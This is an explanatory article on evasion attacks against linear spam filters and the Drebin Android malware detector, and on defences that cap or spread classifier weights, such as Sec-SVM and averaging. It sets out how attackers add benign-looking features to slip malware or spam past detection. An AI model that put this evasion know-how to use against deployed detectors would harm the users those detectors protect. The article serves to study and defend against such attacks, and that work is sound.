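# Evenly weighted and bounded linear detectors for spam and Android malware

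## How does a linear detector work, and how can a few changes defeat it?

A linear detector classifies items as harmful or harmless by adding up numbers. It describes each email or phone app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain word occurs, and holds a weight for each feature. It sums the weights of the features that are present, adds a constant, and flags the item if the total is zero or more. Spam filters have used such sums since the late 1990s. Drebin, a 2014 detector for malicious Android apps that researchers still use as a reference point, also uses them. The method is fast enough for a phone, and anyone can see which features led to an alarm.

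This simplicity also makes a linear detector easy to evade. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, an attacker can push a harmful item below the detection threshold by changing only a few features. Several groups have tried to fix this by training detectors that spread their weight over many features, or by capping each weight. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) capped the weights of Drebin and called the result Sec-SVM (secure support vector machine).

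### From an email or an app to a row of zeros and ones

A linear spam filter starts from a vocabulary. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, built theirs from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had marked as spam or legitimate. It had just under 290,000 features, most of them words and other tokens from the subject line and body. A feature is 1 if the token appears in a message and 0 if it does not.

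Apps need a little more preparation. An Android app is a package containing a file of compiled code and a manifest, where the developer declares the app's parts and what they require. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracts strings from both files without running the app and sorts them into eight sets, four from each file.

| Set | Read from | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
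| S1 Hardware components | Manifest | Hardware the app asks for | Camera, GPS |
| S2 Requested permissions | Manifest | Permissions the app asks for | Sending text messages |
| S3 App components | Manifest | Names of the app's parts | A service name shared by variants of one malware family |
| S4 Filtered intents | Manifest | System messages the app listens for | "The phone has finished starting up" |
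| S5 Restricted API calls | Code | Calls to system functions that need a permission | A call whose permission the app never requested |
| S6 Used permissions | Code | Permissions the app both requests and uses | Sending text messages, if the code does so |
| S7 Suspicious API calls | Code | Calls common in malware | Reading the phone's identity number |
| S8 Network addresses | Code | Internet addresses in the code | The address of a server that controls infected phones |

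In a collection of 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, this gave roughly 545,000 distinct strings. Each app becomes a row of about 545,000 zeros and ones, nearly all of them zeros because an app contains only a small share of the strings. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, later worked with 1,461,078 features in a 2025 competition on robust Android malware detection. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, still count detectors built on such presence-or-absence features among the state of the art, although the Drebin extractor they use sorts its strings into nine categories.

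### The score and the false alarm rate

Write x for the row of zeros and ones, w for the row of weights and d for the number of features. The score is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and the detector flags the item if f(x) ≥ 0. A positive weight counts as evidence of malware, a negative weight as evidence of a benign app. The constant b, known as the bias, settles how much evidence an alarm requires. Absent features contribute nothing, so in practice the program only adds up the weights of the strings it found.

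An invented example detector has a bias of −1 and six features. Three have positive weights: permission to send text messages (+2.0), a call that reads the phone's identity number (+1.5) and starting up with the phone (+0.5). Three have negative weights: using vibration (−1.8), playing media (−1.3) and looking up the location (−0.2). A malicious app with only the first three features scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 3, and the detector flags it.

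Real detectors have far more features, but most of the weight that matters for a given app can still be on very few of them. SecML's *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for a software library that simulates attacks on classifiers, trains a linear detector with 1,227,080 features on part of the Drebin dataset. For one malicious app, a call that reads the name of the mobile network operator accounted for 15% of the total weight on the app's features, and permission to send text messages for nearly 13%. The ten largest contributions made up about two thirds of the total, compared with just under half for a benign app.

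Raising the bias catches more malware but also flags more benign apps, so the detection rate (the share of malware caught) means little without the false-positive rate (the share of benign items wrongly flagged). Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate and report the detection rate at that setting. For Android the usual setting is 1%. Drebin caught 94% of malware at that level, which Arp and colleagues equate to one false alarm per 100 installed apps. The 2025 competition excluded any detector that exceeded 1% because, as Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues explain, frequent false alarms annoy users and block apps for no reason. Results at other settings are not directly comparable. The SecML tutorial allows 2%, and Lowd and Meek allowed 10% for spam, partly because the volunteers had mislabelled some of the mail.

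### How training sets the weights

A spam filter of the naive Bayes type gets each weight by counting: the weight of a word is the logarithm of how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine, or SVM, which chooses all the weights together. Let y be +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a benign one. The SVM looks for the w and b that minimise

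½ w·w + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

where the sum runs over all training apps.

The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for an app on the correct side of the line with a score at least 1 away from it, and otherwise grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. For a malicious app, a score of 2 gives a loss of 0, a score of 0.4 gives 0.6, and a score of −1, which means the detector misses the app, gives 2. Minimizing the hinge loss alone would favor weights that fit accidental patterns in the training data. The first term, the regularizer, counters this by penalizing large weights, and the number C sets the balance between the two terms.

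How a regularizer charges for weights depends on the norm it uses, a norm being a way to measure the size of a list of numbers. Three of them matter here, and the list (3, −4, 0) shows the difference:

- The l1 norm adds the absolute values: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value: 4.

The standard SVM uses half the square of the l2 norm as its regularizer. Squaring gives one weight of 4 the same penalty as sixteen weights of 1, so the standard SVM already slightly discourages large weights. An l1 regularizer depends only on the sum of the absolute weights, not on how that sum is divided among them, and in practice it drives many weights to exactly zero. The l-infinity norm depends only on the largest absolute weight.

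Norms also measure how much an attacker has changed a row. With yes-or-no features, the l1 norm of the difference between the original row and the altered one is the number of features that differ. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues use this measure to limit the attacker to k changed features.

### The cheapest way past a linear detector

Suppose an attacker knows the weights and wants to change as few features as possible. Changing a feature from 0 to 1, or back, moves the score by exactly that feature's weight, regardless of the app's other features, so the attacker can find the best changes by ranking the features. Demontis and colleagues rank them by the absolute value of their weights and go down the list. The attack removes a feature if it is present, has a positive weight and can be removed. It adds a feature if it is absent and has a negative weight. The attack stops when it reaches the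 maximum number of changes allowed. The minimum number of changes needed to evade detection is the smallest m for which the m largest usable weights, in absolute value, add up to more than the score.

The invented app above scored 3. If the attacker can only add features, adding vibration and media playback lowers the score to 3 − 1.8 − 1.3 = −0.1, so the app passes after two changes. If the attacker can also remove features found in the code, the two most effective changes are adding vibration and then removing the call that reads the identity number, which lower the score to −0.3. The attacker can't remove the permission to send text messages, which has the largest weight, because the malware needs it.

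This recipe is optimal only when every change carries the same penalty for the attacker. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) let the penalty vary by feature, which turns the attacker's problem into a version of the knapsack problem. This is hard to solve exactly, but they give a workable approximation. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) point out that if features could take any value, an attacker would need to change only the one with the most weight relative to its penalty, pushing it as far as necessary. A yes-or-no feature can be flipped only once, after which the attacker has to move on to the feature with the next largest weight. Because of this limit, spreading weight evenly across features can force the attacker to change more of them.

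In the SecML tutorial, adding fewer than ten features got half of the malicious apps past the detector, though the demonstration used only ten apps. The attack takes place in feature space, meaning that the program edits an app's row of zeros and ones but never produces a modified app. Some altered rows may not correspond to any working app, which is why Herzog and colleagues treat such attacks as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker could do. Attacks on real apps have to meet further conditions.

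### Why attackers add more than they remove

An attacker can add features to malware more easily than remove them, because removal can break the harmful function. An extra permission in the manifest does not affect what the app already does, but removing a permission disables whatever depended on it. Renaming a component in the manifest requires matching changes in the code. Removing a system call from the code can break the app, since Android checks an app's integrity as it runs and closes it if it finds a problem. Hiding a call may add other calls that look suspicious. Demontis and colleagues therefore simulate one attacker who can only add features and a stronger one who can also remove features from the code, while neither can remove anything from the manifest.

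Adding content also has limits, because a detector could ignore code that the app never reaches. An attacker would then have to alter code that runs, where a mistake could break the app. Still, most work on the subject restricts attackers to additions, which can be enough to defeat a linear detector. The malicious evidence stays in the app, but the detector adds up all the evidence, so benign evidence can cancel it.

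### Good words

Spammers were exploiting this before Android existed by padding their messages with words typical of ordinary mail. Dalvi and colleagues measured the effect on a naive Bayes filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unmodified, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

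That spammer knew everything about the filter, an assumption Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. They studied what a spammer could do with less knowledge, and named the practice a good-word attack. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but, like an SVM, fits them jointly. A spammer with no access to the filter could pick words that are common in, say, news articles and rare in spam. With the best such list for each filter, adding about 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 words did the same for maximum entropy. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but had to send more than 60,000 test messages in each case.

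The weights explain why the order of the two filters reverses. Lowd and Meek rescaled them so that a total of −1 would free the median blocked message. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, where a single well-chosen word could therefore supply more than half of the required total. Large weights are a danger mainly when the attacker can find them. The maximum entropy filter was also more accurate on unaltered mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages, so testing accuracy on such mail would not have revealed the weakness. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a setting that favoured smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

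### What the attacker knows

Android malware researchers took up the earlier question of how much the attacker knows and defined fixed levels of knowledge. Demontis and colleagues distinguish three levels that recur throughout this literature, and in each the attacker knows which features the detector uses.

In a mimicry attack, the attacker has a separate collection of malicious and benign apps but doesn't know the trained detector or the learning method behind it. The attacker estimates each weight as the share of malicious apps that have the feature minus the share of benign apps that have it, then works down the ranking as before. With these changes, the malware increasingly resembles a typical benign app. In a limited-knowledge attack, the attacker also knows the learning method, trains a substitute detector on the separate collection, and uses its weights. In a perfect-knowledge attack,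 the attacker has the real weights. Demontis and colleagues think this case is unlikely in practice but include it because it shows the worst that can happen for a given set of permitted changes.

### Sparse attacks and sparse weights

A sparse attack changes few features, while a detector with sparse weights has mostly zero weights, which saves storage on a phone. Arp (2019), in *Efficient and Explainable Detection of Mobile Malware with Machine Learning*, shows that sparse weights can make sparse attacks more effective. Arp trained two SVMs on the Drebin dataset, one with an l1 regularizer and one with the usual l2, and assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge who could change any feature, which favors the attacker. The l1 version relied on about 5,000 features and the l2 version on more than 100,000, although most of the l2 version's weights were close to zero. Both detected malware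 well without an attack. After a single feature was changed, the detection rate fell by 16% for the l1 version and by 8% for the l2 version.

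## Why should spreading the weight make evasion harder?

Changing a yes-or-no feature moves the score by that feature's weight, so no single change can move it further than the largest weight in the detector. Write M for the absolute value of that largest weight, which is the l-infinity norm of w. An attacker who changes K features lowers the score by at most K × M. The detector flags every score of zero or more, so the attacker escapes only if K × M is greater than f(x), which means

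K > f(x) / M

The attacker therefore has to make more changes when M is smaller, provided f(x) stays the same. The bound holds for any mix of additions and removals, however much the attacker knows, because an attacker who has to guess the weights can't do better than one who knows them. It may be much too low, though, because it assumes that every changed feature has the largest weight and that the attacker can change it in the useful direction. A real app may have few such features.

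The bound also depends on the features being yes-or-no. Small weights don't protect against an attacker who can change k features by any amount. For that case, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) uses a classifier that multiplies each feature by its weight and leaves the k largest and k smallest products out of the sum. Counts fall between yes-or-no features and features that can change without limit. One test case in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) is a malicious-PDF detector whose 114 features count keywords, and an attacker can insert the same keyword repeatedly. The simulation capped each count at the highest value in the training data. Changing one feature can then lower the score by its weight times the whole range of the count, so a small weight on a feature with a wide range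 is still dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose a malicious app scores 1.9 and the attacker can exploit a feature whose weight has an absolute value of 2.5. Changing that feature lowers the score to −0.6, and the app passes. If training had capped the absolute value of every weight at 0.5 and the app still scored 1.9, three changes would lower the score to 0.4 at best. The attacker would need at least four changes, and four would be enough only if the attacker could find four usable features with weights at or near the cap.

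These weights are realistic. When Demontis and colleagues trained detectors on the Drebin dataset, the largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 for the standard SVM and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. It was about 1 for a detector that averages many SVMs, a method from earlier work on spam. A malicious app with a score of 1.9 would need at least two changes to evade that detector.

A small largest weight does not protect a detector by itself, because what matters is how large the malicious app's score is relative to that weight. If every weight and the bias of the first detector are halved, it still flags the same apps, because halving a number does not change its sign. The largest weight is now 1.25 and the malicious app scores 0.95, so one change still lowers the score to −0.3 and the app evades detection. Dividing the original numbers by five reduces the largest weight to 0.5, the same as in the capped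 detector, but the score falls to 0.38 and one change is still enough. The ratio of the score to the largest weight is 0.76 in all three cases.

Training could in principle satisfy a cap by shrinking all the weights in this way, but the hinge loss penalizes any malicious training app that scores below 1. The loss is zero at a score of 1.9 and 0.62 at a score of 0.38. If the training data allow it, getting the same score from more features satisfies the cap with a lower loss.

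### The sensitivity argument

To remove the problem of scale, Demontis and colleagues assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to one. This costs nothing, because dividing the weights and the bias by the same positive number leaves every decision as it was. They then define the detector's sensitivity as the fall in the score per unit of change:

Δf = (f(x) − f(x′)) / ‖x − x′‖

Here x′ is the altered app, and the l1 norm measures the change, so for yes-or-no features the denominator is simply K. The worst K changes use the K largest weights. Writing |w₍₁₎| for the largest absolute weight, |w₍₂₎| for the next and so on, this gives

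Δf ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎| = M

The second step holds because the average of several numbers can't exceed the largest of them. With d features whose absolute weights sum to one, M lies between 1/d, when all the absolute weights are equal, and 1, when a single feature has all the weight. For the 10,000 features that Demontis and colleagues kept in their experiments, the lower limit is 0.0001. Minimising the worst-case sensitivity therefore means minimising the l-infinity norm, which is smallest when the detector's absolute weights are all equal.

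Demontis and colleagues present this result as new to research on attacks against machine learning, where the case for even weights had been intuitive. The derivation may have been new, but Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, had already used the same remedy, a limit on the l-infinity norm, to protect linear classifiers against an adversary who deletes or corrupts features. Spam was one of their examples. They reasoned that an l2 regularizer allows a large weight on one feature if small weights elsewhere make up for it. In the extreme case, if one feature happens to match the label perfectly in the training data, an SVM with l2 regularization is likely to put most of its weight on that feature, and an adversary then needs to corrupt only that one.

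The sensitivity argument is incomplete because it accounts for M but not f(x). Two detectors whose absolute weights both sum to one can give the same malicious app very different scores, and the one with even weights may barely distinguish malware from benign apps. Even weights also make knowledge of the detector less valuable to an attacker, which is both an advantage and a drawback. Demontis and colleagues observe that if all absolute weights were equal, an attacker could pick features at random and do as well as with any other choice. The attacker would still need to know which features count as benign, but not the exact weights.

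### Dual norms

The l-infinity norm appears in these formulas because the attacker's changes are measured by their number. A different measure of the changes leads to a different norm of the weights. For any way of measuring changes, the dual norm of w is the furthest that a change of size 1 can move the score. The list of weights (3, −4, 0), whose three norms are 7, 5 and 4, shows how this works if features can take any value:

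| Measure of the change | Most effective change of size 1 | Movement of the score | Dual norm of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1: the sum of all changes | Change only the second feature, by 1 | 4 | l-infinity |
| l2: the square root of the sum of squares | Change the first feature by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 | l2 |
| l-infinity: the largest change to any feature | Change the first and second features by 1 each | 3 + 4 = 7 | l1 |

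Dividing the score by the dual norm of the weights gives the distance from the app to the detection boundary, measured in the same norm as the attack. This geometry predates the security literature. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the same quotient the robust radius of a linear classifier. In the worked example, this radius is 3.8 in the l1 norm, so the attacker has to change four features, because each feature can only be changed whole.

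The table also shows that even weights are not robust in general. Zhao warns that relying on many weak features makes a detector vulnerable when an attacker can shift all of them slightly. If 10,000 features each have a weight of 0.5, shifting every one by 0.001 in the harmful direction moves the score by 5, far more than the 1.9 in the example. Demontis, Russu and colleagues therefore distinguish sparse attacks from dense ones. Someone who tampers with a photograph may prefer to alter every pixel a little, which slightly blurs it, while a spammer wants to change as few words as possible. A feature that records whether an app contains a certain string cannot shift by 0.001, so for Drebin the l1 norm is the natural measure of an attacker's changes.

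### Regularization as protection against a worst case

Robust optimization means choosing the decision with the best outcome under the worst disturbance within some limit. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) applied it to SVM training and found that the familiar regularizer follows from the calculation without being added separately.

In their setting, an adversary may disturb the training items, and the sizes of all the disturbances together may not exceed a budget c. Training has to find the w and b with the smallest total hinge loss under the worst disturbance the budget allows. Xu and colleagues proved that this problem has the same solutions as minimising

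c · ‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

where ‖w‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the disturbances, and the sum runs over the undisturbed training items. The theorem requires that no linear detector classifies all the training items correctly.

The proof uses this condition to ensure that, for any w and b, at least one training item is on the wrong side of the boundary. That item's hinge loss is positive and rises by exactly as much as its score moves in the wrong direction. If the adversary spends the whole budget on this item, its score moves by c · ‖w‖*, and the total loss rises by the same amount. No other use of the budget raises the total loss more, because an item's hinge loss never rises by more than its score moves, and splitting the budget between items does not move their scores further in total. The worst-case loss therefore equals the ordinary loss plus c · ‖w‖* for every w and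 b, so the same w and b minimise the worst-case loss and this sum.

If the disturbances are measured in the l2 norm, the formula gives the standard SVM, apart from the squaring of the norm, which a different constant can offset. So the standard SVM has some robustness, but to noise that affects all features slightly. If the disturbances are measured in the l1 norm, the matching regularizer is c · M. Demontis, Russu and colleagues drew this conclusion for evasion attacks. According to Demontis and colleagues, the weight bounds of Sec-SVM are essentially equivalent to adding an l-infinity regularizer to the usual l2 one. An l-infinity regularizer penalizes only the largest absolute weight, so every other weight can grow to the same size at no extra penalty. Strong regularization therefore tends to produce many weights of exactly ±M.

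The theorem shows that two training problems are equivalent. It does not show how many changes to a particular new app the detector will withstand, and its adversary differs from a malware author in several ways. With an l1 budget, the worst disturbance in the proof goes entirely into one feature of one training item. If c is 50, that feature moves by 50, whereas a real yes-or-no feature can only switch between 0 and 1. The item may also be benign, although malware authors have no reason to alter other people's benign apps. For yes-or-no features, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the damage, which may be far above what any attacker could do.

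### A budget for each app

In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies each malicious app separately and a change to one uses up nothing that was available for another. It makes more sense to give every malicious app its own budget of e changes. These changes lower the score by at most e × M, and the hinge loss of a malicious app is largest when its score is lowest. The worst-case loss is therefore

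max(0, 1 − f(x) + e × M)

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this formula in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. For any convex loss that does not increase as the score moves in the right direction, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at a score reduced by the budget times the dual norm. The formula is exact when features can take any value. For yes-or-no features it gives an upper limit, which an attack reaches only if at least e usable features have weights of size M.

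In the worked example, the capped detector has a worst-case loss of 0 for one change, 0.1 for two and 1.1 for four. A loss above 1 means the score has fallen below zero and the detector misses the app. The detector with a weight of 2.5 has a worst-case loss of 1.6 after one change.

To bring the worst-case loss to zero, training has to give a malicious app a score of at least 1 + e × M. Benign apps keep their ordinary hinge loss, which is zero at scores of −1 or below. The largest weight, M, is now part of the loss on malicious apps and no longer appears in a separate penalty. Raising M by one unit adds e to the loss of every malicious app that scores below 1 + e × M, but does not change the loss of those far enough above that level. Training can also raise the bias to lift all malware scores at once, but this pushes benign apps towards the threshold, and their losses limit how far the bias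 can rise.

Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets and rejected them as overly conservative. To cover every disturbance that a shared budget of c allows, each of m training items would need its own budget of c, which allows a total disturbance of m × c. This objection is sound for random noise, which is unlikely to disturb every item by the maximum amount at once. But malware authors may well alter every app they release, so separate budgets are more realistic for evasion.

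Globerson and Roweis (2006) tightened the formula in *Nightmare at Test Time*, an earlier paper on classifiers that lose some features after training. They replaced K × M with the sum of the K largest contributions that features actually make to an item's score. If an app's four largest contributions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, deleting those features lowers the score by 1.4, while K × M allows for a drop of 2.0. They objected to generic methods of spreading weight because such methods ignore which features matter for the task. In a synthetic test with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, they trained their classifier to handle the loss of any one feature. As the informative feature went missing from more test items, a standard SVM's error rose, while their classifier's error stayed roughly constant.

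The extra precision of Globerson and Roweis's method requires much more computation. The number of variables in their training problem grows with the number of training items times the number of features, and they considered it feasible for about a thousand of each. The training sets of Demontis and colleagues had 30,000 apps and 10,000 features, which would mean about 300 million variables. A cap on each weight adds no variables. Globerson and Roweis also modelled only the deletion of features, so the contributions in their model come from features that are present, whereas malware authors mostly add features.

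### When the attacker can only add

An attacker who can only add features must use ones with negative weights to lower the score. If N is the absolute value of the most negative weight, K additions lower the score by at most K × N, so evasion requires more than f(x) / N additions. This attacker can't exploit positive weights, whatever their size. Capping a weight of +2.5 on the permission to send text messages at 0.5 would therefore discard evidence without making any addition less effective.

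The theorem of Xu and colleagues doesn't cover add-only attacks because it requires a symmetric set of disturbances, meaning that for any weights, the adversary can push a score as far up as down. The per-item calculation still works if N replaces M. It suggests a strict limit on negative weights and a looser one on positive weights, or no limit on positive weights for features that the attacker can't remove. Demontis and colleagues chose bounds that can vary between features, rather than a single l-infinity regularizer, with such differences in mind. Neither of their simulated attackers can remove anything from the manifest, so large positive weights on manifest features are safe from both.

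### Unequal changes and grouped changes

Suppose p_j measures how hard feature j is to change, in hours of work or in risk of breaking the app. The attacker then looks for the largest fall in the score per unit of difficulty, which is the largest |w_j| / p_j. This maximum replaces M, and the best defence caps each |w_j| in proportion to p_j instead of uniformly. If removing a certain call takes four times as much work as adding a string, a weight of 2.0 on the call is as useful to the attacker as a weight of 0.5 on the string.

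Demontis and colleagues suggest extending their method by giving larger weights to features that are harder to change. They add that treating all features alike may be preferable in practice, because it is hard to tell which ones are difficult to manipulate. Dekel and colleagues assigned each feature a value and limited the total value the adversary could delete. However, these values represent how informative a feature is, and an informative feature may be very easy to fake.

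One edit can also change several features at once. Drebin derives several of its features from the same code, so adding one system call may switch on both a feature for the call and a feature for the permission it uses. If a single edit adds four features with weights of −0.5 each, it lowers the score by 2.0, and the app that scored 1.9 evades detection after one edit even though every weight is within the cap. The maximum that matters is then the largest total weight that one edit can move. Capping individual weights does not limit this total and may not reduce it at all. If several strings always occur together because they belong to the same software library, training can divide one large weight among them, and an attacker who adds the library still gets the full effect. Some of the features that change along with the intended one may have positive weights, which works against the attacker.

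Spreading the weight may also do little to hinder an attacker who can easily add hundreds of features. The required number of changes grows in proportion to f(x) / M, so cutting the largest weight to a fifth multiplies that number by five at best. After enough changes, the malware's row of zeros and ones is almost identical to that of a benign app. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that no learning algorithm can then separate the two reliably. They rely on the difficulty of making so many changes without breaking the app or leaving traces.

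### When the cap lowers the score as well

The comparison between weights of 2.5 and 0.5 assumed that the malicious app scored 1.9 either way. A cap can also lower that score, which removes some or all of the benefit.

The invented app from earlier scored 3, with positive weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. It passed after adding vibration (−1.8) and media playback (−1.3). The bound requires more than 3 / 2.0 = 1.5 changes, so two was the minimum. If every weight is capped at 0.5 in absolute value and the bias stays the same, the app scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding vibration lowers the score to zero, which the detector still flags, and adding media playback lowers it to −0.5. The attacker still needs two changes. The largest weight is a quarter of what it was, but the ratio of the score to the largest weight has dropped from 1.5 to 1.

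Real training does better than this, because it chooses all the weights afresh under the cap and can draw on features that previously had little weight. This works only if the app contains other evidence of malice. Dekel and colleagues call such redundancy a necessary prerequisite of their approach, and it matters here too. If an app has n features with positive weights, each at most M, and the bias is zero or negative, its score can't exceed n × M, so the ratio f(x) / M is at most n. Whatever weights training produces, the bound can't guarantee that a malicious app with five such features will withstand more than five changes.

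If capped weights separate malware from benign apps less cleanly, more benign apps score close to the malware, and keeping the false-positive rate at 1% requires a lower bias. The lower bias reduces every malware score by the same amount, so an attacker needs fewer changes to evade detection.

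## How were weights evened out in spam filters, and did it help?

Spam researchers began spreading weight over many words about a decade before Demontis and colleagues capped the weights of Drebin. They trained filters to work without their most useful words, averaged many filters into one, or trained a filter twice with rescaled features. These filters usually withstood more changes than standard ones, but the gains were often small, and none of the methods limited the size of any single weight.

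### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis assumed that an adversary deletes K features from every email, always the ones whose loss does the most harm. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0. Training then looks for the w and b that minimise

½ w·w + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x) + s)

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the correct decision on that email. For a spam message these come from words with positive weights, and for a legitimate message from words with negative weights. Besides attacks, Globerson and Roweis wanted to protect against ordinary change. A word like "hurricane" may be a good sign of spam in the training data and be missing from the spam of a few months later.

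The difficulty is that the worst K features depend on the weights, which training is still adjusting. Globerson and Roweis got around this by rewriting s as the smallest possible value of

K · z + Σ v_j

where the sum runs over the features, no v_j is negative, and z + v_j is at least as large as the contribution of feature j. Suppose the contributions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and K is 2. The two largest add up to 1.5. Setting z to 0.6 and the three values of v to 0.3, 0 and 0 gives 2 × 0.6 + 0.3, which is also 1.5, and no other choice gives less. Training can now minimise over w, b, z and v together, and standard software for quadratic problems can do this. The drawback is that every email needs its own v for every feature, hence the heavy computation.

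The solution also shows how the method evens out the weights. In a standard SVM, each weight is a sum over the training emails:

w_j = Σ y α x_j

Here α is the influence of an email on the result, which is zero for emails that the SVM classifies correctly with room to spare. With worst-case deletion the formula becomes

w_j = Σ y α x_j (1 − λ_j)

where λ_j, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the adversary deletes feature j from that email. The values of λ for one email add up to K. If the adversary keeps deleting the same word, that word loses much of its weight, while words the adversary leaves alone get no such discount. This is what Globerson and Roweis meant by robustness tailored to the task.

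They also considered a weaker adversary who has to delete the same K features from all emails. This assumption is less pessimistic, but they knew no way to train against such an adversary except trying every possible set of K features. K often had to be around 10 in their experiments, and even a filter with 57 features has about 43 billion sets of 10.

### Results on digits and spam

The first test on real data used images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Globerson and Roweis picked twelve pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, that a standard SVM confused more than 5% of the time, and trained on only 50 images of each digit. They deleted up to 150 pixels from each test image. Their classifier's error rose more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted.

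The test deleted pixels at random, whereas the training assumed the worst case, so the best K was much smaller than the number of pixels deleted. It was 25 for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing. Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each pair of digits and each level of deletion, using 200 extra images with the same amount of damage as the test images. They chose the SVM's settings with such images too, so the comparison was fair, but a spam filter's operator would not normally know in advance how many words spammers will change.

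The two researchers tested their spam filter on SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, and on 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, described by 185 terms. About 40% of each collection was spam. They again trained on very little data, 50 emails, and deleted up to 50 terms from the test emails. On SpamBase their filter made fewer errors than the SVM even with nothing deleted. On the private mailbox it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which both filters did no better than calling every email legitimate.

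The advantage on undamaged SpamBase mail suggests that part of the benefit had little to do with attacks. Globerson and Roweis thought that either the mail had changed over time or the SVM had overfitted its small training set. With tens of thousands of training emails, overfitting would be less of a problem and the advantage might shrink. The spam tests followed the same procedure as the digit tests, so they measured how well the filter works when words are missing, but didn't simulate a spammer who chooses which words to remove. They also didn't include good-word attacks.

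### Averaging and reweighting

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed methods that take less computation and are of the generic kind that Globerson and Roweis had criticised. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) took up the idea in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*. They report that Kolcz and Teo started from the observation that training gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data. A spammer can guess many of these words without seeing the filter, so training should avoid overemphasizing the strongest words and underemphasizing the weaker ones, even if this makes the filter somewhat less accurate on ordinary mail.

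Kolcz and Teo judged robustness by a lower bound on performance under attack, which they obtained by simulating an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter. This bound is useful because spammers wrote the messages in any test set to get past earlier filters, not the one being tested.

One of their methods, averaging, trains L filters on the same emails but gives each a different random selection of the words. The final score is the average of the L scores:

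f(x) = (1/L) Σ (w·x + b)

where the sum runs over the L filters, each with its own w and b. This is again a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the L filters collapse into a single linear filter, whose weights are the averages of theirs. It takes L training runs but is as fast to use as any other linear filter. The collapse also rules out one common argument for combining classifiers, which is that an attacker would have to fool several of them. Here the attacker faces one list of weights and can rank them as before.

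An invented filter with three words shows why averaging can still help. Trained on all three, it gives word A a weight of 2.0 and words B and C 0.4 each, because A is the best evidence and leaves little for the others to explain. Now train three filters on two words each:

| Words available | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 0.6 | – |
| A and C | 2.0 | – | 0.6 |
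| B and C | – | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Word A's share of the total weight falls from 71% to 50%, mostly because the third filter can't use A and so relies on B and C. If B and C didn't help identify spam on their own, their weights would stay small in that filter too, and averaging would only shrink all the weights together.

Kolcz and Teo's other method, feature reweighting, needs only two training runs, so it takes at most twice as much computation as ordinary training. The weights from the first run determine how to rescale the features for the second. Rescaling matters because the regularizer penalizes the weights of the rescaled features. Suppose the first run gives a word a weight of 2.0, and the second run represents its presence by 0.5 instead of 1. To have the same effect on the score, the word now needs a weight of 4.0, and the SVM's penalty of half the square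 rises from 2 to 8. The penalty for using other words that carry similar evidence is now lower by comparison, so the second run tends to shift weight to them. To flatten the weights, the rescaling has to shrink the features with large first-run weights most.

### Bagging and random subspaces

Biggio and colleagues noticed that Kolcz and Teo's averaging was nearly identical to the random subspace method, an established way to make classifiers more accurate. They wondered whether bagging, a better-known relative, would even out weights too. Bagging gives each classifier all the features but a different random sample of the training emails, drawn with replacement. Some emails appear several times in a sample, and about 37% do not appear at all if the sample is as large as the original set. A word that seems highly informative in the full training set may seem less so in some samples. They had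 no mathematical proof that this would even out the weights, so they tested it.

They needed a single number for evenness and built it from a curve that Kolcz and Teo had proposed. Let F(k) be the share of the total absolute weight held by the k largest weights, and n the number of features. The evenness measure is

E = 2/(n − 1) · (n − Σ F(k))

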